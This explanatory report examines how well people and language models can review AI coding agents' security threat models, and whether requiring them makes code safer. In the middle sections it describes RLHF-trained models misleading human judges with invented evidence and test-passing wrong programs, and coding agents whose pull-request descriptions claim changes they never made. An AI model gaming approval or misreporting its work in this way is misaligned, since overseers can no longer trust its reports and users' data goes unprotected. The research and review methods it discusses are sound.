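The last column gives the number of correct decisions, which is the real threats students accepted plus the invented ones they rejected. Guessing would give ten on average, so the students with both aids did barely better than chance. The language model's advice mostly made students accept more threats, whether real or invented. All 21 students who had this advice took the first answer they got, and only two of them had hands-on experience in security.

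The groups had only about ten students each, and ChatGPT-3.5 was much weaker than current models. Better advice would presumably lead to fewer wrong decisions, but it might also give people less reason to question the first answer.

Later results on diagrams are no more encouraging. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries judged a similar mixture of real and fabricated threats. For students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, the data-flow diagram made no significant difference. The students still regarded the data-flow diagram as useful.

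Conference slides by Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, summarise the full version of the pilot experiment. Participants did no better with a diagram or a language model than with neither, and no better with both than with one. The slides give no figures and don't state whether the participants were the professionals the original plan called for, so it remains open whether experienced reviewers would do better.

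The diagrams may have left out information the readers needed. Sion, Yskout and colleagues argue in *Security Threat Modeling* (2020) that plain data-flow diagrams represent security concepts, data and deployment poorly. In the invoice service, a forged payment notice works only if the API fails to check the signature, but the diagram shows only an arrow from the payment provider to the API.

These experiments also covered the easier part of a reviewer's job. None of the students had to find a false mitigation claim or a missing threat. Either error can cause the firm to lose a customer's invoices, while a false threat that a reviewer accepts leads only to some wasted work.

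### An accurate diagram and a wrong one

Diagrams help people answer questions about the code itself. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students two Java applications to analyse in consecutive weeks. Each student had the source code and a short description in both weeks, and in one of them also had a data-flow diagram with links from its parts to the corresponding lines of code. The six tasks included listing the services that a given service contacts and stating whether those connections are encrypted.

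| Average score | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| All answers (of 9) | 4.79 | 6.75 |
| Outgoing connections (of 2) | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Encryption of those connections (of 2) | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Evidence for all answers (of 9) | 3.08 | 2.71 |

With the diagram, students scored 41% higher on their answers (p = 0.0025) and took about the same time (35 minutes instead of 34). But they got no better at pointing to the code that proved an answer. The small drop in the last row could easily be due to chance.

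Students who used the links in at least four of the six tasks scored 315% higher on evidence than the others. This is weaker support for the links than it appears, because students chose whether to use them and the researchers used the same links as the answer key for evidence. Anyone who copied the right link was therefore correct by definition.

The diagrams in this experiment came from the code, and nobody received a deliberately wrong one, but the students' habits suggest how often they would have checked one against the code. Across the 144 answers they gave with a diagram available, they reported using the diagram 88 times and the source code 55 times. In 34 of those 55 cases, they used neither the diagram nor its links. So at most 21 of the 88 answers that used the diagram also used the source code, not counting any code the students saw by following a link.

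Listing the PDF worker's outgoing connections would expose the logo fetch. But a reviewer working from the agent's declared diagram would list none, while one with only the code might notice the call to `requests.get`. The firm should therefore give its reviewer the extracted diagram, with the declared one beside it for comparison.

### When approval becomes the target

Training can make a language model's wrong documents harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. If raters approve of threat models that convince them, this training often rewards true statements, but it can also reward a confident tone, an official-looking technique number or a table without gaps.

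Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence that this happens under ordinary conditions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
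|---|---|---|
| Answers about stories (reward model trained for this task) | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness hardly improved. After the training, the models wrote less readable programs and defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The programming half is closer to what a coding agent does. In a trial run, the researchers noticed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Some of the resulting programs were wrong but passed every test the human judges wrote. The invoice agent's ownership test, which covers the display page but not the PDF download, would satisfy a reviewer in the same way.

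Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut off the stories after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it couldn't reliably reward correct answers. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

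Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original, and the sign of a model exploiting its reward disappeared. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but that sign did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

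They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the experiment had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead and doubt only that the 2024 experiment measured how strong that incentive is. So the percentages in the table are poor estimates of what a current coding agent does.

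A judge who can't see the story can assess an argument only by how convincing it sounds. The same is true of a reviewer who reads the threat model without the code, or a second language model that receives only the document.

A firm that never trains a model can still create a mild version of this pressure in conversation. Suppose the owner tells the agent that the part about PDF downloads looks thin. The agent can add the ownership check to the download route or just add a paragraph, and either would satisfy the complaint. "A's user downloaded B's invoice" is better feedback, because adding a paragraph won't change the test result.

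### Descriptions that don't match the code

Nobody has published a count of false mitigation claims in agents' threat models. The nearest measurement concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, submitted with a description for its maintainers to accept or reject. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7%.

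The rate is low partly because of how they measured it. Their program scores each pull request on three clues: whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. In a sample of 600 that two of the researchers labelled by hand, 74.2% of the pull requests the program flagged were real mismatches, and it caught 54.8% of all real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 406 × 0.742/0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. That estimate still excludes descriptions that were only partly wrong.

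The invoice agent's false claim would probably pass this check. A pull request described as "adds an ownership check for invoices" that changed `api/invoices.py` would score well on all three clues, even though the download route in another file was still open. So a firm can't assume that only 2% of its agent's mitigation claims are false.

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions by type of mismatch. In 45.4%, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. In a threat model, the first type corresponds to a false mitigation claim and the second to a missing data flow.

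Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest. Most of that difference comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates were about 62% and 83%, so the overall figures may overstate how often human reviewers notice these mismatches.

Even this smaller difference may have other causes. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains any changes at all and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so presumably some of the rejected pull requests were unfinished. A maintainer can reject an empty change without comparing its description with the code. Some of the accepted pull requests may have contained good code with a bad description, or been wrongly flagged. The acceptance rates therefore don't measure how often maintainers noticed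 a false description.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read all 46 cells of a threat table and the code they refer to in seconds, which makes it an attractive first reviewer, but it can accept threats it should reject. Students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot accepted more invented threats when they had ChatGPT's advice. Mbaka and Tuma also cite a 2023 study by Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, which found that language models sometimes supported popular misconceptions about security, more often when the question was repeated.

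Models can also rate an answer higher because it is longer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained lists and added reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool than GPT-4, but a threat table with boilerplate in every cell is padded in the same way, so the firm should remove the boilerplate before any model rates the table.

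Models may also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), language models rated summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The models tested are now old, and judging a summary is more a matter of taste than judging a signature check. Still, if the same model writes and reviews the threat model, a good review is weak evidence that the threat model is correct.

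Changing the reviewer's task may help more. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Language models acting as judges did so 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it.

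The firm could arrange something similar for each mitigation claim. One agent would argue that the defence works and another that it doesn't. Both would have to cite lines of code, and a script would check that the lines exist. For the claim about invoice ownership, the opposing agent would only need to cite the download route. The method suits questions with two possible answers, so it doesn't suit the open question of which threats are missing.

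An agent that has to find fault will usually raise an objection even when nothing is wrong. A test can show whether the objection is right, as with the supposed flaw in OpenSSL, so an objection should end with a request someone can send or a line of code someone can read. If the opposing agent can offer neither, the owner shouldn't spend time on the objection.

The firm can also test its reviewer, whether human or AI. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly judged threat modeling tools by comparing them with people, and proposes using applications with known vulnerabilities instead. The firm could adapt this on a small scale by taking a threat model that somebody has already checked, inserting three false mitigation claims, such as that the PDF worker encrypts its files, and counting how many the reviewer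 catches. Three claims are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a reviewer who approves all three probably isn't comparing the document with the code.

### The charge that it is only paperwork

A document that readers can't reliably judge may be harmful if it reassures them. Safety engineers have argued for years about whether safety cases do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Like a threat model, it lists dangers and explains what its authors have done about them.

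The best-known criticism comes from the Nimrod Review, a 2009 report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. He had investigated the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case could have revealed the fire risk. Instead, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser supported approval without properly checking the work.

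An owner who has used an agent's code for months without trouble may approach its threat model the same way. The agent will fill in every section, so the threat model will look more finished than the Nimrod's safety case did.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that having to show that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that it is safe and interpret what they find accordingly. She recommends that analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

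Her criticism applies to only part of a threat model. To list the threats, the agent already has to consider what can go wrong, which is the question she recommends. The mitigation claims are more prone to the bias, because the agent has to find code and a test to support each sentence it has already written. The firm's requirement that the test must fail when someone removes the defence works against this bias, because the agent has to look for a result that would count against the test.

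Requiring a threat model may make people take it less seriously. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) reports how 13 practitioners at seven organisations introduced the practice. Most wanted the initiative to come from developers, because they expected a team under orders to merely tick boxes. One said, "the moment you start forcing threat modeling, people naturally lose enthusiasm". The people who receive an agent's threat models can lose enthusiasm too, and if a forty-page document arrives with every release, they may start approving them unread.

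Defenders of safety cases reply that a written structure makes an argument easier to attack. If a document states its assumptions and which evidence supports each claim, a critic can pick out the weakest step. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record reasons why each claim might be false and to answer them. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, concentrating them on the main risks, and writing them so that the people who use the equipment can understand them.

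The invoice service illustrates the defenders' point. The entry "Invoices are private" is too vague to criticize. An entry that names `api/invoices.py` and one test could prompt a reviewer to ask which other files return invoices, but the added detail helps only if someone asks.

Neither side has strong evidence. The Nimrod Review is a thorough account of one disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases prevent others. The Dutch evidence consists of opinions from practitioners at a few large organisations, all of them directly involved in threat modeling. The defenders' most relevant data come from Schneider's students, who answered more questions correctly with a structured diagram but rarely looked at the code as well. Those results support giving reviewers structure only if it is accurate, which is what a reviewer of an agent's threat model has to find out.

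### A review in one hour

If the firm can pay a developer for one hour to review the agent's threat model, the developer should start with the parts that a result already contradicts and leave the prose for last. Reading the document from beginning to end would use up the hour on the agent's most fluent prose.

Before the developer reviews the document, scripts can compare the declared diagram with the extracted one, run the tests, remove each defence to see whether its test fails, and list every route without a test. If a second language model has also reviewed the document, the developer should read its verdict last, because the students in the pilot readily accepted the first advice they got.

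| Minutes | What the developer examines | In the invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Divergences between diagram and code | Reads the line in `pdf/render.py` that fetches the logo and asks who chooses the address |
| 20–45 | Mitigation claims without a test, or with a test that covers less than the claim | Logs in as company A's user and requests the PDF of company B's invoice |
| 45–60 | Assumptions and inferred rules, with the owner on the phone | Asks when each person's access has to end |

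The developer should check divergences first because each one can be traced to specific code and because they affect all the later checks. If the agent left out a data flow, for example, it can't have claimed any mitigations for it. If the comparison produces dozens of divergences, the developer should confirm that a few are real and not differences in drawing style, then send the document back, because there is little point in testing the claims of a threat model that describes a different system.

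Untested claims come next, starting with those that protect what the owner cares about most. If a request would show whether a defence works, the developer should send it rather than judge the defence from the code. With two test companies already set up, the request for another company's PDF takes a minute or two. Claims can wait if their tests pass with the defence in place and fail without it.

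The call with the owner needs a fixed time, or the first two parts will take up the whole hour. The developer should ask about past events rather than read the assumptions aloud for approval. The owner could easily just say yes to "Do customers report people who leave?", whereas asking "What happened the last time somebody left one of your customers?" may reveal that nobody told the firm for three months, and that the owner had expected the login to stop working within a day.

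No experiment has compared this order with any other. Following it uncovers all three of the invoice service's faults, but the example has exactly one fault for each part of the hour, and a real service's faults won't be spread so evenly. If the developer runs out of time, the most useful thing to hand over is a list of the untested claims, so the owner can decide whether to pay for a second hour before customers start using the service.

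## Whether writing a threat model makes the agent's code safer

A threat model that nobody reviews would still be worth requiring if writing it made the agent's code safer. An agent that has just described how a customer might read another company's invoices may remember to check who owns an invoice when it writes the download route. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether the threat model is accurate, because a mediocre threat model could improve the code more than an excellent one.

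### A trial of the requirement

To test whether writing a threat model makes the code safer, researchers would give an agent the same coding tasks with and without the requirement to write one first. They would then run functional and security tests that the agent has never seen on the resulting programs. The main result should be the share of all tasks for which the program passes both kinds of test.

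The share of *working* programs that are secure is a worse measure, because it rises when the agent breaks insecure programs. Suppose 60 of 100 programs work and 30 of those are secure, which is 50%. If the threat model's only effect is that the agent breaks 20 of the insecure ones, the share rises to 75% (30 of 40), although the number of secure programs is still 30.

A trial that compares agents asked for a threat model with agents given only the task needs two more groups, because any gain might come from the mere mention of security or from the extra planning.

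| Group | What the agent does before coding | What a comparison with the threat-model group would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Nothing extra | Whether the requirement helps at all |
| Reminder | Reads one sentence telling it to follow security best practices | Whether a threat model does more than a sentence |
| Ordinary plan | Writes a design plan of similar length without mentioning security | Whether the security content matters |
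| Threat model | Writes the diagram, the threats and the planned defences | |

The researchers should finalize the tests before the agent starts, as in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). They should also block web access, because *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working on open-source projects often searched online for the original fix. Security scores will still be too favourable in every group because tests can't cover every malicious input, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out.

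The trial also needs about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, assuming one task in five comes out differently with the threat model.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that required a threat model before the code, though it may have missed one. Sion and April's verification contract is similar in that a person approves it before coding, but their experiment counted how many planted faults the tests found. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the agent names likely weaknesses, or is told them, before it writes code.

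### Naming weaknesses before the code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects. Each feature's original human-written code contained a vulnerability that was later fixed, and the security tests are based on those fixes. In one experiment, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) chose the relevant weakness types from a list before writing the code.

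*BaxBench* (2025) instead has models write complete web backends. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and each finished program is then attacked. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, quotes BaxBench's published scores for Claude Opus 4.5. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, ran most of the same benchmark with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. In their method, a language model predicts the likely weaknesses, and a program adds descriptions and remedies from MITRE's catalogue to the coding prompt.

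| Benchmark and model | What the model had before coding | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | A general reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| | Weaknesses it chose itself | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| | The weakness that the tests check | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing extra | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| | A general reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% |
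| | The weaknesses that the tests check | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | Nothing extra | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| | A general reminder | 64.6% | 37.3% |
| | Weaknesses that a language model predicted | 62.0% | 42.2% |

Naming weaknesses increased the number of secure programs in all three comparisons but reduced the number that worked. On SusVibes, having the agent write its own list led to five more secure programs out of 186, which could easily be chance, and 13 fewer working ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the one-sentence reminder achieved about four fifths of the gain from naming the tested weaknesses, so a threat model would have little room to improve on the reminder in these tests.

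On SusVibes, the agent also listed an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, although only 1.1 were relevant. Its lists included 67% of the relevant types when its code was secure and 56% when the code worked but was insecure. An agent can therefore identify a threat and still write code that is vulnerable to it.

Choosing relevant weaknesses seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues replaced the predicted weaknesses with random ones from the same catalogue, the share of code rated safe fell from 91.2% to 44.2%. The share peaked with three to five weaknesses and fell as the list grew, dropping below 40% for C++ with 100 weaknesses. If that applies to threat models, a page with the few threats that matter would help more than a table with 46 filled cells. However, these ratings came from a trained classifier that agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated code.

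The same experiments offer some support for writing the threat model first. Models that criticised and revised their own finished drafts reached 54.9%, compared with 91.2% for models told of weaknesses in advance. But the advance warnings came from Gemma 4 31B, a larger model than those writing the code, so the order may not explain the difference.

### Requirements and plans

Farinha tested something closer to the owner's approved page by giving Claude Opus 4.7 security requirements, selected from a manual, before it wrote code. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The number that also worked rose only from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

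When the same model built BaxBench's 28 scenarios as an agent, the requirements didn't increase the number of programs that were both secure and working, which fell from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in another. These runs were too small to rule out a useful effect. Farinha, who also wrote the manual he was testing, estimated that 28 tasks gave him about a 14% chance of detecting a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

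Some correlational evidence links planning itself to safer code. Wang and colleagues examined working programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for SusVibes and found that secure ones more often followed a plan that addressed the relevant weakness. The correlation was modest (r = 0.285), and it may arise partly because an obvious weakness is easier to both plan for and avoid.

The researchers also trained a smaller model on two sets of examples of similar size, only one of which included exercises in security planning and test writing. On one benchmark, 32.2% of the programs written by the model trained on that set were secure and working, compared with 24.1% for the model trained on the other set. On a second benchmark the difference was smaller, and neither version beat the model without this training. A firm that rents its agent can't train it this way, and requiring an agent to write a plan may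 not have the same effect as training it to plan.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 120 tasks from real web projects and found that settings with more reasoning tended to do worse than faster ones. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to include the ordinary plan in the trial.

### Feedback from an analyzer

The firm could spend the same effort on a static analyzer, which checks the code the agent has written. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using one. In the methods that use the fewest resources, a program stops the model when the analyzer flags a line, deletes that line and any code after it, and inserts the warning before the model continues. The following results are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 73 Python tasks that the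 benchmark's designers chose because analyzers flag typical solutions to them.

| Method | Works and is secure | Works and has no analyzer warning | Output compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Warning inserted as a code comment | 45.7% | 22.4% | At most 1.9 times |
| Warning inserted in the prompt | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 times |
| Several rounds of repair | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 times |
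| Self-criticism, no analyzer | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 times |

A separate language model judged the code's security. With self-criticism, one model improved its code without outside information, which is encouraging for threat modeling. But self-criticism made no difference for a second model and lowered a third model's score from 34.7% to 25.6%.

Analyzer feedback also stops helping when the analyzer flags nothing. On a benchmark with fewer recognisable coding patterns, it flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. A threat model could in principle cover some of the remaining weaknesses, but none of these experiments directly compared threat models with analyzer feedback.

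### Coding errors and design flaws

Most of these tests check for coding errors or for protections that almost any web service needs. All 120 tasks by Lian and colleagues cover four types of weakness: SQL injection, scripts injected into web pages, access to files outside a permitted folder, and text that the server runs as a command. BaxBench checks 13 types, including access control. SusVibes covers 79 and uses real fixes, which makes it the best of the three for testing design flaws. But an agent in SusVibes can't ask an owner questions, so it can't learn a rule that is missing from both the request and the repository.

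The results therefore suggest that general warnings might help with two of the invoice service's three faults. A warning about server-side request forgery might lead the agent to restrict the logo fetch, and one about missing authorization might lead it to check ownership on the download route. The third fault concerns the owner's rule about people who leave a customer company, and no general warning contains that rule.

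A trial could test such rules by giving each task a scripted owner, with a script that includes one rule missing from the task description. The owner would answer questions truthfully but offer no other information. Agents in every group could ask questions, and a hidden test would check whether their code enforced the rule. If the threat-model group asked about leavers more often and then enforced the answer, the requirement would have prevented a design flaw that a reminder about best practices probably wouldn't have.

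### What the requirement costs

The agent's tokens are probably the smallest cost. ThreatForest's single-call comparison cost $1.33 per application, though a firm that asks for a new version after every change pays each time. The agent itself may also not read all of a long document. Farinha's server returned 45,000 to 76,000 characters of requirements per task, and in most sessions the agent read only part of them.

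People's time costs more. A one-hour review of each weekly release takes 52 hours a year, on top of the time the owner spends on the short page. The coding experiments used automatic scoring, so they don't show whether this time is well spent.

Lost functionality is the best-measured drawback. *PRECEPT* (2026) lists rejecting valid input among the ways an agent can misapply security knowledge. In Farinha's tests, one program required passwords of at least eight characters and failed because the functional test used "pass1", though the test was arguably at fault. When he retested the agent-built programs with more realistic values, those written with the requirements did as well as the others or slightly better, but he chose the new values after seeing the first results.

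Other losses were real errors, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. An agent told to consider tampering might similarly write code that rejects legitimate billing addresses because they contain unusual characters.

The firm can tell the agent to treat threats as concerns, not as reasons to change required behaviour, but Lunghi and colleagues found that such an instruction may not be enough. On BaxBench, an analyzer flagged a network setting that the task required. Although the models had instructions to put the task first, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. The firm therefore needs functional tests, including some with unusual but valid input.

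False assurance is harder to measure. In the analyzer experiment, inserting warnings as code comments more than doubled the share of working programs without warnings, but the share that were both secure and working fell. Anyone who looked only at the analyzer's report would have thought the code had improved. An approved threat model could mislead people in the same way if they then read the code less closely.

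Suppose 30% of an agent's changes contain a vulnerability and the reviewer catches half of these, so 15% of changes go live with one. If requiring a threat model reduces the 30% to 25%, but the reassured reviewer catches only 35% of the vulnerabilities, 16.25% of changes go live with one. More vulnerabilities then reach the live service, even though the agent writes safer code. With these invented numbers, the requirement makes the service safer only if the reviewer still catches more than 40%. Researchers could measure the actual effect on reviewers by giving them the same flawed code with and without an approved threat model.

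### Results that would justify the requirement

| Result of the trials | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| The threat-model group writes more secure and working programs than the reminder and ordinary-plan groups | Require the threat model before coding as a working aid, even if nobody reads it |
| It does no better than the reminder group, but reviewers find more faults with the document | Use the reminder for coding, and require the threat model only as evidence for the reviewer |
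| It writes safer code, but reviewers find fewer faults with the document | Require it before coding, and have reviewers examine the code before they see it |
| The code is no safer and reviewers find no more faults | Drop the requirement |

Until someone runs these trials, a reasonable choice for the invoice service is a short page, written before the code, that lists the owner's rules and the three to five most likely threats. The agent can read the whole page, and it takes the owner a few minutes. No comparable evidence supports the 46-cell table as a working aid, so the firm should require it only if a reviewer will use it.
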